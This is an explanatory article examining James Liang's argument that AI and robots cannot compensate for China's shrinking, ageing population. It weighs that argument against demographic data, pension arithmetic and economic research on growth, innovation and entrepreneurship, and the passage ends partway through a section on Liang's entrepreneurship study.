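# James Liang's argument that AI cannot offset China's shrinking and ageing population

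## James Liang, China's falling birth rate and his argument in outline

James Liang (Liang Jianzhang, 梁建章) is a Chinese businessman and population economist who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will not make up for China's falling birth rate. China's population began to shrink in 2022 and is ageing quickly. Liang thinks a country with advanced AI needs a large young population more than it did before, and that the Chinese government should spend heavily to get one. He disagrees with some commentators who consider it fortunate that machines able to do human work are arriving just as workers grow scarce.

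Liang, born in 1969, took a master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech and spent eight years at the software company Oracle before co-founding the travel website Ctrip in 1999. He has chaired the company, now Trip.com Group, since 2003. He turned to economics in mid-career, completing a doctorate at Stanford in 2011 under the labour economist Edward Lazear with a thesis on human capital and entrepreneurship, and is now a professor at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management. Since about 2012 he has campaigned against China's limits on births, above all the one-child policy, which the government relaxed to two children in 2015 and to three in 2021. *Too Many People in China?*, which he co-wrote, examined the economic damage from the one-child policy. *The Demographics of Innovation* (2018) linked a country's inventiveness to its population, and his novel *After Immortality*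 (2020) explored his concerns in fiction. His philosophy, which takes its name from his book *Innovationism*, holds that innovation and passing its results on to later generations give human life a purpose.

Liang is also vice chairman of a think tank, the YuWa Population Research Institute. It emerged around 2021–2022 through the efforts of Liang and the economist Ren Zeping, according to the translator David Cowhig (2026), in *2026: 130 Years of Chinese Historical Population Change Report 2026*. Its chief researcher, Huang Wenzheng, does much of the demographic analysis. YuWa publishes reports on births and on the cost of raising children. The 2026 cost report, summarised by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, put the cost of raising a child to age 18 at about 579,000 yuan, or six times China's GDP per person. YuWa is an advocate as well as a research body, so its figures need checking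 against outside sources. Its reconstruction of Chinese births since 1895, built from censuses and life tables, peaks at 32.16 million in 1963 and falls to 8.05 million in 2025, which is within 2% of the official count for that year.

### China's births and ageing in figures

China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), and its population fell by 3.39 million to about 1.405 billion. Six years earlier, China had 14.7 million births, according to *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute.

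The crude birth rate in 2025 was 5.63 births per 1,000 people. This rate depends on both how many children women have and how many women of childbearing age there are. Demographers therefore prefer the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a population without migration holds steady in the long run. It is about 2.1 rather than 2.0 because some children die before they can have children of their own and slightly more boys than girls are born.

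Liang (2026) put China's fertility rate for 2025 at about 0.98 in *梁建章：中国如何维持800万的出生人口？*, an October column on how the country could maintain 8 million births a year. BOFIT also puts the rate below 1.0. At 0.98, each generation is a little less than half the size of the one before.

China's births would fall even if its fertility rate held steady, because the number of potential mothers is falling. Working forward from the 2020 census, Liang counted 187 million women aged 20 to 39 in 2020 and 173 million in 2025, and expects 152 million in 2030. The 2030 figure involves little guesswork, since all of these women are already alive. With the current number of women, a fertility rate of 1.0 yields about 8 million births a year. To keep births at 8 million over the next few years, the rate would have to rise to 1.1 or more. Liang expects it to fall to about 0.78 by 2030 unless the government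 does more for parents. This forecast is much less certain than his count of women, because it assumes that China will repeat South Korea's figures from 2018 onwards, when South Korea's rate was also 0.98, about eight years later.

If a country has the same number of births every year, its population eventually settles at that number times life expectancy. Liang (2023) used this in *Demographer James Liang on China's extremely low fertility*, a translated article from January of that year, to show that 9 million births a year and a life expectancy of 80 would sustain only about 700 million people. By the same calculation, 8 million births would sustain about 640 million, or 46% of China's current population. In his October 2026 column, Liang gives the share as 40%.

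Fewer births also mean an older population. In *养老保险制度可持续性的挑战与应对*, a May 2026 paper on pensions, the economist Cai Fang cited a projection by the China Population and Development Research Center that the share of people aged 60 and over would rise from 22.8% in 2025 to 31.6% in 2035. The share aged 80 and over, who need the most care, would nearly double, from 3.1% to 5.8%. The 22.8% starting figure is close to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's figures for 2025, which are 22.86% for 1 November (*Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025*, 2026) and 23.0% for the end of the year.

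The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people of retirement age divided by the number of working age, and it depends a good deal on the age limits used. BOFIT compared people aged 65 and over with those aged 15 to 64 and got 21% for China, about the same as Japan and Finland in the mid-1990s. Year-end counts from Wang (2026), who heads the statistics bureau's population department, give a slightly higher ratio of 23%. If old age starts at 60 and working age runs from 16 to 59, as in the bureau's own tables, the ratio is 38%.

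BOFIT wrote that, on United Nations projections, China will reach Finland's present ratio by the late 2030s and Japan's before 2050. It added that the change could come faster, because the projections assumed 8.7 million births in 2025. That warning is fair for the 2040s but hardly applies to the 2030s, because a child born in 2025 does not reach working age until 2040.

### The 2017 speech

Liang's best-documented early statement on AI is a speech he gave in 2017 at the Greater China Forum of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, a few months after China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. CGTN published the Xinhua news agency's report of the speech as *Expert: AI cannot replace humans at macro level*. Liang discussed whether AI can innovate, and thought the answer would affect education, politics and even what goals people should set themselves.

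He defined innovation as a useful and original combination of existing knowledge, and split the work into four steps, with Edison's light bulb as the example:

1. Someone raises a question. What device and what material can produce light?
2. Someone defines the space of possible solutions (every material that might glow) and decides how to score them, here by the most light at the lowest cost.
3. Someone tries the candidates that look most likely to succeed.
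4. Someone tests whether the winner really works under different conditions.

Liang called the last two steps micro innovation, and said that AI, big data and automated operation could make them far more productive. He called the first two macro innovation. These require knowledge from several disciplines and an understanding of what people need, and he said machines could not replace humans in them. In economists' terms, AI was a substitute for people in the testing, because it did that work in their place, and a complement to those who frame the problem, because it made their work more valuable.

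This was a reasonable description of how AI was used in 2017, but it was weakly supported as a claim about what machines can ever do, at least as Xinhua reported it. Liang said that the first two steps require breadth and social knowledge, and he gave no reason why a machine could not acquire both.

The speech also leaves a gap that matters more for his later argument. Even if only people can pose the questions, a country does not necessarily need many people. One inventor with a machine that can test a million filaments might replace a laboratory full of assistants, in which case AI would let a smaller population innovate as much as a larger one did. To show that a large population is indispensable, Liang also needs the scale effect, the claim that a larger population produces more innovation because it has more talent and a bigger market. That claim comes from his work on population and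 does not depend on his view of AI.

Liang was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He expected robots to process information in the near future, but not to replace people in services. In the very long run, "maybe 50 years or more", he thought they would do all routine work, including services. Innovation would then be the only growing sector, and demand for it would be unlimited because people will always want more health, travel and entertainment.

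### How AI entered the population argument

For some years after the speech, Liang's case for more births did not depend on AI. In 2019 he wrote that population policy could decide the technology race between the United States and China. The January 2023 article, which he published on the day China announced its first population decline in about six decades, gives the older form of the argument in full and does not mention AI. In it he warns of a heavier burden of care on fewer young people, and of a loss of innovative drive like the one he saw in Japan. As late as October 2025, in a column that Caixin summarised, he attributed China's strength in its trade and technology conflicts to a population larger than that of all Western countries combined.

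In Caixin's list of his columns since then, the first with AI in its title is dated 9 March 2026. In it he argues that without support for parents, AI will make it even harder for young people to have children. By June Caixin was asking him in an interview, *对话｜梁建章：AI时代，人口规模还重要吗？* (2026), whether population size still matters in the age of AI. His answers over 2026 differ from what he said in 2017, so his statements on AI are hard to interpret without their dates.

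### The argument as premises

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows. It is a reconstruction, and the wording is not Liang's.

1. Automation does not remove the burdens of ageing.
2. Innovation needs many people, young people and large markets.
3. AI raises the stakes, because it depresses births and because a shrinking society hands over more of its decisions to machines.

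Therefore China should pay heavily for more births.

The premise about ageing covers supply and demand. On supply, Liang wrote in 2023 that each year's newborns become the main creators of wealth twenty to forty years later, and that they also have to look after the old. On demand, his October 2026 column listed who loses a customer when a child is not born, starting with nurseries, then schools and clothes shops, later the sellers of flats, cars and holidays, and finally hospitals and undertakers. A robot might do the work of an absent nurse, but it will not buy the flat that an absent family would have bought. Timing is a problem for both supply and demand, since a child born in 2027 will not be at work before the mid-2040s, and more births can do nothing about the ageing projected for 2035.

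Liang's premise about innovation contains three claims. The first is that the human resources a society puts into research and development determine how many patents and how much know-how it produces, as Gordon (2026) quoted him saying in *China’s birth rate just hit its lowest point since 1949*, an interview for the magazine *Fortune*. The second, which he made in 2023 and which connects with his academic research on age and entrepreneurship, is that young people in an ageing, slowing economy are less inclined to innovate and start businesses. The third is that the size of its home market is one of China's main advantages. Each claim could hold without the others, since a large population can be an old one and firms in a small country can sell to the whole world.

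The premise about AI combines two largely unrelated mechanisms. Liang (2026) described the first, which works through careers, in a 29 October column, *梁建章：义务教育应该延伸为义务养育*. Entry-level jobs pay relatively little and are easier to replace, while senior jobs demand more skill, so young people study for longer. A woman who takes a master's degree finishes at around 25, which delays marriage and children. The second mechanism is about control. "We need more people, otherwise we'll just yield our control to AI," Liang told Gordon. Liang thinks a society short of people to make things and exercise judgement will delegate more and more decisions to AI.

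Better AI weakens some of these premises and strengthens others. It weakens the premise about ageing, at least on the supply side, and may weaken the premise about innovation if machines learn to frame problems in addition to testing solutions. It strengthens the worries about entry-level jobs and control, which would matter little if AI were weak. Liang can therefore concede much about AI's abilities and keep his conclusion, provided the AI premise can support more of it. The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that money raises births, which he argues for separately.

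The premise about ageing has changed most since 2017. Liang said then that the automation of all routine work was at least fifty years away, but by 2026 he was saying that AI would be able to replace most human jobs. The premise about AI is the newest part of the argument, and nothing in the reported speech corresponds to it.

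## Whether machines can replace missing workers and support the old

Ageing causes three separate economic problems, and AI does not help equally with all of them. A country with fewer workers may produce less. It also has more retired people for each worker, so pensions and care cost each worker more. Its firms may also have too few buyers for what they can make.

Liang made the point about workers in his 2023 article. On support for the old, Buteau's *Lessons from James Liang* quotes him as writing that very low birth rates "increase the social burden of elderly care". In a speech at the Caixin Summit in November 2024, according to The East is Read's *James Jianzhang Liang proposes Beijing invest 10 trillion in birth stimulus*, he named population decline as the root of China's weak domestic demand and deflation, and asked the government to put 10 trillion yuan into raising births.

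### Too few workers

Liang has largely given up the claim that China will run short of workers. In the *Fortune* interview, published on 7 July 2026, he told Gordon that AI was "going to be capable of replacing most human jobs", and asked what would be left for humanity to do. He returned to the question on 19 November in a speech to Trip.com's business partners, saying that machines would take over repetitive work and that innovation would become the most important part of work, as the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (2026) reported in *梁建章：旅行不可能被AI或者机器人替代*. Kuai Keji (2026), also reporting on the speech in *AI替代大量人类工作后干什么？*, adds that he expected automation to keep cutting the cost of appliances and clothes. He said that people with more free time would travel, and that no robot can replace a trip because a person has to be taken to the destination. As chairman of a travel company, Liang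 has an interest in that forecast, but his remarks about work agree with what he told Gordon.

This largely undermines the labour-shortage claim. A technology that can do most jobs may still take many years to reach every hospital and building site, so China could run short of workers in the meantime, or for longer in a few occupations. But more births cannot help in the meantime, because the children would still be at school. A labour shortage would justify more births only if machines still could not do enough of the work once those children had grown up, and Liang now expects that machines will be able to.

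The shortage also looks milder when measured by the extra productivity needed to cover it. Suppose the workforce shrinks by 1% a year for 25 years, to about 78% of its original size. To keep total output level, each worker must then produce about 29% more, or about 1% more each year. China's actual decline may be steeper. MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) reports that the working-age population is expected to fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100. Over 75 years, that would be about 1.6% a year, and output per worker would have to rise at the same pace.

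Keeping output level is a low target for China, however. In *拥抱人工智能，必须投资于人*, a July column on AI and investment in people, Cai Fang (2026) estimates that growth of about 4.4% to 4.8% a year over the next five years would keep the country on course for its 2035 income goal. With a workforce shrinking by 1% a year, output per worker would have to grow by 5.5% to 5.9%. Cai thinks AI could provide some of this growth by moving labour and capital to better uses with less trial and error. Such gains used to come from farm workers moving to cities, but that source is running out. In an August column, *人工智能如何对标高质量发展目标？* (2026), he calls AI-powered robots a necessary response to the labour shortage.

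In *智能社会的就业与退休*, the sociologist Zhang Yi (2025) expects the working week to shrink from five days to four and a half, and perhaps to 35 hours or fewer, if technology advances faster than the population ages. Otherwise, he expects hours to be hard to cut. He adds that enough robots working day and night could in theory meet everyone's consumption needs, provided society distributes the output sensibly. In the illustration above, a cut from 40 hours to 35 would leave total hours worked at 68% of their starting level after 25 years, so output per hour would have to rise by about 1.5% a year instead of 1%.

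Some economists now worry more about a shortage of jobs than a shortage of workers. In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) extended a standard model, in which machines and people compete for tasks, to include AI's ability to teach itself. The model predicted worse unemployment and a wider split in incomes than it did without self-learning. They recommend a planned reduction in statutory working hours, which would make little sense if China were very short of labour. Like Zhang and Cai, they do not present their proposals as a reply to Liang. All of them write about working hours, growth or social security, and largely take population ageing as given.

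### What happened where birth rates fell

The most direct challenge to Liang is *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which examines what happened to economies after their birth rates fell. The paper came out on 24 June, after Liang had spoken to *Fortune*, so he does not respond to it in that interview. The paper cites his 2018 article with Hui Wang and Edward Lazear on demographics and entrepreneurship as one of several accounts of how ageing might slow growth, and concludes that such effects, if they exist, "are not the dominant ones".

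They used data from 1950 to 2020 for countries with more than a million people, excluding tax havens and states in crisis, and for 722 commuting zones, which are local labour markets in the United States. For each place they related income growth to the birth rate 20 years before the growth period began. A simple comparison of population and growth would confuse cause and effect, because people move to places that are already doing well. Births 20 years earlier are less open to this problem. They also controlled for each place's initial income and its initial numbers of younger workers (aged 20 to 45) and older ones (45 to 70).

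Across 107 countries, those with one fewer birth a year per 100 people in 1950 had GDP per working-age adult about 26% (23 log points) higher in 2020, equivalent to 0.46 percentage points of extra growth a year. The United States had 1.6 fewer births per 100 people than Mexico in 1950, and on this estimate the gap accounts for about three quarters of the difference in their later growth. Total GDP showed no significant relationship with birth rates. Countries with fewer births had fewer workers, but higher output per worker made up for it.

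The estimates shrink when the comparison also controls for education, urbanisation, region and, in the American data, the initial importance of manufacturing and farming. The table gives the gain in log points for a birth rate one percentage point lower, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Basic estimate | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, GDP per working-age adult, 1970–2020 | 23 (11) | 4 (12) |
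| Countries, two 25-year periods | 22 (5) | 11 (6) |
| US commuting zones, wages, 1960–2020 | 15 (4) | 7 (2) |
| US commuting zones, two 30-year periods | 11 (2) | 8 (1) |

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gains to labour-saving technology, which firms develop and adopt when young workers are scarce. Their model shows when this can outweigh the loss of the workers themselves. If the number of young workers changes by 1%, GDP changes by

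s × (1 − a/b) per cent,

where s is young workers' share of national income. The term a measures how far more technology reduces the value of an additional young worker, and b measures how quickly the returns to more technology diminish. With no response from technology, GDP simply falls by s for each 1% of young workers lost. When a is greater than b, the expression turns negative and a shortage of young workers raises GDP. This is most likely where machines do young people's work in their place, which is what Liang now expects of AI.

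The data fit this account reasonably well. A birth rate one point lower has reduced the working-age population by about 16 log points thirty years after the smaller generation reaches working age. Labour receives about 60% of income, so the direct loss of output should be 9.6 log points. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, was 15 log points higher in the same comparison, which more than offsets the loss. Countries with lower birth rates also exported more high-tech goods and took out a larger share of patents in computing. The link with automation patents was weaker and statistically significant only in the first decade.

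Acemoglu and colleagues then used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of a smaller population from that of an older one. Civilian deaths occurred at all ages, while military deaths were mostly of young men. Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the 1935 population were associated with GDP per person 9.1 log points higher in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with GDP per person 3.6 log points lower, though that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the gains come from a scarcity of young workers rather than from a smaller population in itself. But the sample is small, and the war changed these countries in many other ways.

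Noah Smith, an economics blogger, objects that the main result across countries nearly disappears when all the controls are included. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary from the research bureau that issued the paper, calls the result robust to controls for education, urbanisation and region. That is fair when the controls are added one at a time, but with all of them together the long-run estimate drops from 23 to 4. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that so many controls leave too little variation among 107 countries to identify an effect. That may be true, but it does not show that the effect exists. Smith also doubts the American results, which are more robust. Talented people and high-tech firms moved to cities such as Boston after 1970, and this could have raised wages there regardless of the birth rate in 1940.

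Smith's point about total GDP matters more for Liang's argument. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error is so wide that a birth rate one point lower could have left total GDP anywhere from about 22% lower to 30% higher. The result is therefore weak evidence that lower birth rates did no harm. Smith adds that GDP per working-age adult is the wrong measure of living standards in an ageing country, because it leaves out many of the people workers support.

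The past may be a poor guide to China. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who compares fertility rates of 1.56 and 0.75. After a century, a population keeps about 40% of its size at the higher rate and about 3.5% at the lower. Both rates count as low, but countries have long experience only of the milder kind. China's rate of about 0.98 lies between the two. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves write that changes as fast as those ahead, particularly in China, are "outside the support of the historical evidence".

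Chinese evidence from milder times is consistent with theirs. They cite a 2007 study by Li and Zhang, which found that between 1978 and 1998 growth was faster in provinces where more of the population was Han Chinese and so subject to the one-child policy. Wei Jiahui and Gu Naihua (2023), in *老龄化能否促进中国劳动节约型技术创新？*, found that ageing encouraged robot patents in China between 2003 and 2021, mainly through a more skilled workforce and less so through more research spending. The historical record is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of young workers must shrink an economy, but a much weaker reason to expect China to get through the coming decades unharmed.

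### Who pays for pensions and care

Higher productivity helps pay for pensions less than one might expect. China once planned to move towards a system in which workers save for their own retirement, but Cai notes in his pension paper that this has not happened. Today's contributions still largely pay for today's pensions. In such a system, the share of wages that workers must contribute equals the ratio of the average pension to the average wage, multiplied by the number of retirees per worker.

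If pensions are half the average wage and there are 0.4 retirees per worker, the contribution rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. That ratio of retirees to workers is close to China's present one if old age is counted from 60. If the ratio doubles to 0.8, the contribution rate doubles to 40%. Higher productivity does not lower the rate as long as pensions stay at half the average wage. If AI triples wages, pensions triple too, and workers still contribute 40%.

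The rate can stay lower if pensions grow more slowly than wages. To hold it at 20% with 0.8 retirees per worker, the average pension would have to fall from half the average wage to a quarter. If wages doubled by then, which takes 25 years at 2.8% a year, a quarter of the average wage would buy what half buys now, so retired people would be no poorer than today's but would not share in 25 years of growth.

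Alternatively, the government can tax the income from machines. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and profits the other 40%. Pensions then cost 24% of national income. Workers contributing 20% of their wages cover half of that, and a 30% tax on profits covers the rest. Without such a tax, AI could make pensions harder to fund by reducing the number of contributors. If machines put a quarter of the workers out of a job, there would be 1.07 retirees for each remaining worker, and the contribution rate would have to rise to 53%.

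Chen (2025), in *Experts warn of social security challenges in age of automation*, reports that Zheng Gongcheng, president of the China Association of Social Security, considers it plausible that automation will replace 70% of manufacturing jobs. Zheng says the people who lose these jobs may receive lower benefits during the transition. The gains from automation may also go to those who need them least. In the model used by Acemoglu and colleagues, they go to the owners of capital and to older, skilled workers. Zhou Yanzhi (2026), in *国际货币基金组织：AI能对冲老龄化，却可能让财富向老年人集中*, reports the International Monetary Fund's view that AI can offset ageing in Asia but may concentrate wealth among the old. A country could then struggle to pay the pensions of old people who own little, even if old people as a group were wealthy.

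Cai has the most developed answer. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* ("Social security in the age of AI", 2025), he proposes that China turn social protection from mainly a safety net for people whom work and family have failed to support into a normal entitlement for everyone. The government would spend a larger share of GDP on it and would start before all the gains from AI had arrived, on the principle that distributing first helps growth. In his 2026 pension paper, he also argues for basing pensions on shared productivity gains. This approach addresses the right problem, because it makes support for the old depend less on the number of young workers. But it also depends on gains that may come late or turn out small, and on the government being willing to collect them.

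More births would eventually lower the ratio of retirees to workers, but for about twenty years workers would have more children to support. Someone born in 2027 would help the pension system in 2050 only by having a job and paying contributions, and Liang himself expects AI to be able to do most jobs. His pension argument therefore depends on the new generation finding work in innovation or in other occupations that machines do not take over.

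Care for the old may be one of these, and the number of people aged 80 and over is rising fast. Huang Shisong (2026), in *数智时代如何有效应对人口老龄化*, an article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, is optimistic that technology can relieve the shortage of carers. He lists wearable monitors, rehabilitation aids, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, some of them only now entering use. A photograph with the article shows a more modest device, a terminal with an emergency button that connects the user to relatives and local staff. A town in Hefei has installed these terminals free in 67 households of very old people or old people living alone. They save people the work of watching, but someone still has to come when the button is pressed. In his November speech Liang said that as machines take over housework, companionship at home, above all for children, will matter more. If the same holds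 for the old, their care will still require people even after factories can run without workers.

### Whether there will be enough customers

Weak demand is the problem AI seems least likely to fix, since machines are not customers. Smith argues on these grounds that scarce labour doesn't always speed up automation. Firms buy robots because they expect to sell what the robots make, and fewer people means fewer customers.

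Total spending, however, depends on how much each person spends as well as the number of people. A smaller population with higher incomes can buy as much as a larger, poorer one, though it will buy different things. Huang expects older consumers to spend more on suitable housing, health and care, and sees this as a growing market for Chinese technology. Liang himself assumes in his tourism forecast that people with more leisure will spend more per head. He also lists businesses that lose a customer when a child is not born. The list is accurate for nurseries and schools, but their losses need not reduce total spending.

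Whether they do depends largely on who receives the income from AI. If it goes mainly to wealthy owners, who save much of it, output can rise while most households have little more to spend. In his July column, Cai warns against growth with strong supply and weak demand, and wants the government to share the gains by investing in people. Better pensions would help, since people who feel secure about old age need to save less. To soften AI's disruption of jobs, Cai also recommends in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* reforming welfare and household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence.

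Births raise demand at once, because a baby needs food, clothes and a larger home, but they don't help the labour force or pensions until the child grows up and works. The 10 trillion yuan that Liang asked for in 2024 would probably have raised spending too, partly because families would have had more money whether or not they had another child. Paying the same sum to poor pensioners could also have raised demand, so weak demand alone does not justify spending the money on births.

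## Whether innovation still needs a large young population

If machines take over routine work, as Liang expects, innovation will be the main economic activity left to people. His case for more births therefore depends on whether innovation needs many people, especially young ones. In a June interview, Analyse Podcast's *Innovation and Heritage Are the Same Coin with James Liang* (2026), he compared a society to a brain, whose power depends on how many neurons it has and even more on the connections between them. He argues that once a country is rich enough to do more than feed its people, a larger population gives it more talent, more exchange of ideas and more users for new products. He thinks an ageing population does separate damage, because older people hold the posts in which the young would learn to run a business.

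### More people, more talent

Liang applies the claim about talent to the technology contest between China and the United States. He told Analyse Podcast that China has about three times as much research talent and can therefore explore more paths at once, so he regards American restrictions on chip exports as a temporary obstacle. Nvidia has had twenty years to build its lead, but he thinks no technology stays ahead much longer than that, and the restrictions push Chinese researchers to look for another route. He is optimistic about China in the medium term but pessimistic about it twenty years from now, when the small generations born recently will have grown up. In *Interview with James Liang on Demography and Innovation*, Bi (2026) summarises Liang's view of the contest as a race that depends largely on which population ages first.

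But the number of innovators also depends on the share of people who innovate. Liang estimated in the June interview that this share is about 2%, and expected it to reach 5% or even 10% as routine work disappears. By his own forecast, China could have more innovators than it has now even if its population halved to 700 million, since a 5% share would be 35 million people, compared with 28 million today. Many of them would not be researchers, as Liang's examples of innovators include a travel blogger who finds a good hiking trail.

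Better schooling could also increase the number of potential innovators. Mei, Kennedy and Mazzocco (2023), in *China Is Growing Old Before It Becomes Rich*, note that Chinese people entering the workforce have about 12 years of education, compared with 7 for those about to retire. Rural schools are still poor, and many children alive today are likely to contribute less than they could with a better education. Improving those schools would produce results sooner than raising the birth rate.

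### What happens to ideas when the population shrinks

The economist Charles Jones has a formal version of the link between population and ideas. It is not Liang's model, but it makes the talent claim precise. In a talk, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones explained the logic in a few words: ideas come from people, so living standards depend in the long run on how many people are looking for them. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asked what happens if that number falls. In the model, the stock of ideas A grows at the rate

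a × L^λ / A^β,

where L is the number of researchers and a is a constant. (In Jones's simplest version everyone can have ideas, so L is the whole population.) The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers add, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the stock grows. Jones takes β to be about 3 when λ is 1, based on case studies of research productivity.

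If L falls at a steady rate η and A is growing at rate g today, A eventually levels off at

(1 + βg/λη)^(1/β)

times its present level. With λ = 1, β = 3, initial growth of 2% and researchers declining by 1% a year, this is 7^(1/3), or about 1.9. Growth stops because a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year forever will only ever do as much research as today's workforce would do in 100 years. If the number of researchers falls by 1.6% a year, the possible pace for China's working-age population this century, A levels off at about 1.7.

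The table shows A as a multiple of today's level under three assumptions about research effort.

| Years from now | Falls 1% a year | Stays constant | Grows 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 1.69 | 1.91 | 7.39 |
| Long run | 1.91 | No limit | No limit |

A shrinking population is much worse than a constant one in the very long run, but the difference is small for decades, reaching about 6% after 50 years. Most of the early slowdown occurs because ideas get harder to find. Keeping growth at 2% would require research effort to rise by 6% a year, and no plausible birth policy could supply enough people for that. In the past, countries could raise the share of their people doing research, but that share cannot rise forever.

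Jones also gives Liang a reason to argue for acting soon. When parents in the model choose how many children to have, a society that raises births early enough can keep both its population and its living standards growing, but one that waits too long ends up with stagnant living standards and a vanishing population, even if it then adopts the best available policy.

But the relevant population in this model is the combined population of all countries that produce ideas, because ideas spread across borders. A Chinese patient benefits from a drug discovered in Boston. The model therefore supports concern about falling births worldwide more than it supports the claim that China needs more people than its rivals. To support the claim about China, Liang has to assume that a country keeps much of the benefit of its own ideas, as it might with military technology or with chips it refuses to sell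 to other countries.

### Adding AI to the research workforce

Jones noted that AI could overturn his result by making ideas easier to produce. The outcome depends on how AI and human research efforts combine.

If AI can substitute for human researchers, total research effort is the sum of the two, and growth can continue with a falling population as long as that total rises fast enough. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models AI agents as an additional class of research worker and finds that long-run growth continues, and is faster the more effective AI is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of model as Jones's, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and adds rapid growth in AI research effort. In that model, productivity is about 50 times higher a decade after AI research effort matches that of humans, an increase that would otherwise take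 more than 300 years.

If AI complements researchers, people remain a bottleneck. Suppose research consists of ten equally demanding tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do nine in unlimited quantities. Every researcher can then work on the tenth, so total research effort rises tenfold. After that, it falls as the number of researchers falls. In the earlier example, A would still level off, but at about 3.9 times its present level instead of 1.9. Further automation would also help, since giving AI half of the remaining human work raises research effort as much as doubling the number of researchers.

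Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied the complement case in more detail. They call the tasks that machines cannot yet do "weak links", because these tasks limit output however productive machines become at other tasks. In their simulations, the production of both goods and ideas gradually becomes automated. If AI continues the historical pattern of the American private sector, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are automated.

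Jones expects some of these links to last. He writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that humans must still decide "what hypothesis to test", which is close to Liang's 2017 point about posing the question. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, while the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti reaches 13%.

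This disagreement matters for birth policy because a child born in 2027 will turn 30 in 2057. That child may well be useful as a researcher in the slow scenario, but in either of the fast ones, AI will be doing nearly all research by then or soon after.

AI already does some research work, at least the kind done on a computer. Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, and language models that can increasingly write code in place of software engineers. Humans had posed the protein-folding problem long before AlphaFold, so its success is weak evidence that AI can choose questions worth asking.

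The gain depends on how much of the work is left to people. If AI could do a quarter of research tasks without them, but progress was still limited by how fast people did the rest, research effort would rise by only about a third. The gain would grow as AI took over more tasks, and if it took over most of them within twenty years, few would be left for today's newborns. Software research is unusually easy to automate, though, because experiments run quickly and the results are easy to measure, whereas a drug trial has to wait to see whether patients get better.

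More AI research may not always mean faster progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models researchers who combine existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. AI makes distant combinations easier, but competition and the new opportunities each discovery creates can push researchers back towards safer, closer ones. Beyond a certain level of automation, this slows the growth of knowledge. The result depends on the model's parameter values, and the slowdown does not come from a lack of people, so it gives little support to a campaign for more births.

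A Chinese model seems to support Liang more directly. Han Yonghui and Liu Yang (2024), in *少子老龄化、工业智能化与宏观经济波动*, simulated a fall in China's labour supply with and without industrial automation. Without automation, output dropped at once and stayed below its normal level. With automation, output rose by nearly 0.08% after five quarters, because machines replaced production workers and firms invested more. The gain disappeared by the seventeenth quarter, and by the twentieth output was 0.02% below normal. The number of researchers had fallen, so fewer new products reached the market.

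However, Han and Liu assumed that machines could replace production workers but not researchers. They based this on the technology of the time, writing that machines could not "for now" fill the gap. Their simulation therefore shows only what follows if research remains a human job. Their "long term" is also only about five years. They recommend investing in skills and in the quality of innovation, which would help well before a larger generation grew up.

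Liang expects AI to overtake people in raw brainpower. He told Analyse Podcast that human brains together are still tens of thousands to a million times larger than the digital ones, but that this will reverse in 10 or 15 years. A child born in 2027 would still be at school then. He concludes that people will be needed to keep control of innovation, which is different from arguing that they will be needed to produce it.

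### Younger societies and new firms

Liang's second mechanism concerns the age of a population more than its size, and he has done original research on it. Liang, Wang and Lazear (2014), in *Demographics and Entrepreneurship*, a working paper that became their 2018 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, start from the idea that a founder needs both creativity and business skill. They assume that creativity declines with age. Business skill comes from holding responsible positions, and a worker's chance of holding one depends on rank, which they define as the share of the workforce younger than that worker:

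s = (e^(ra) − 1) / (e^r − 1).

Here a runs from 0 at age 20 to 1 at age 65, and r measures how quickly successive generations shrink. In 2010 r was 0.22 in Japan, −0.10 in the United States and −2.18 in Uganda. A 35-year-old therefore outranked about 31% of the workforce in Japan, 34% in the United States and 58% in Uganda. In an older country, people of every age have more people above them and wait longer for promotion. By the time they gain experience, they have lost some of their creativity.

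The model predicts that older countries will have fewer founders at every age, with the widest gap in the middle of working life. Liang and colleagues tested this on the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, a survey of about 1.3 million people in 82 countries between 2001 and 2010. They counted as entrepreneurs people who owned and managed a wage-paying business no more than 42 months old. A median age 3.5 years (one standard deviation) lower was associated with an entrepreneurship rate 2.5 percentage points higher, a difference of about 40% of the average rate. The published version of *Demographics and Entrepreneurship* reports the same effect.

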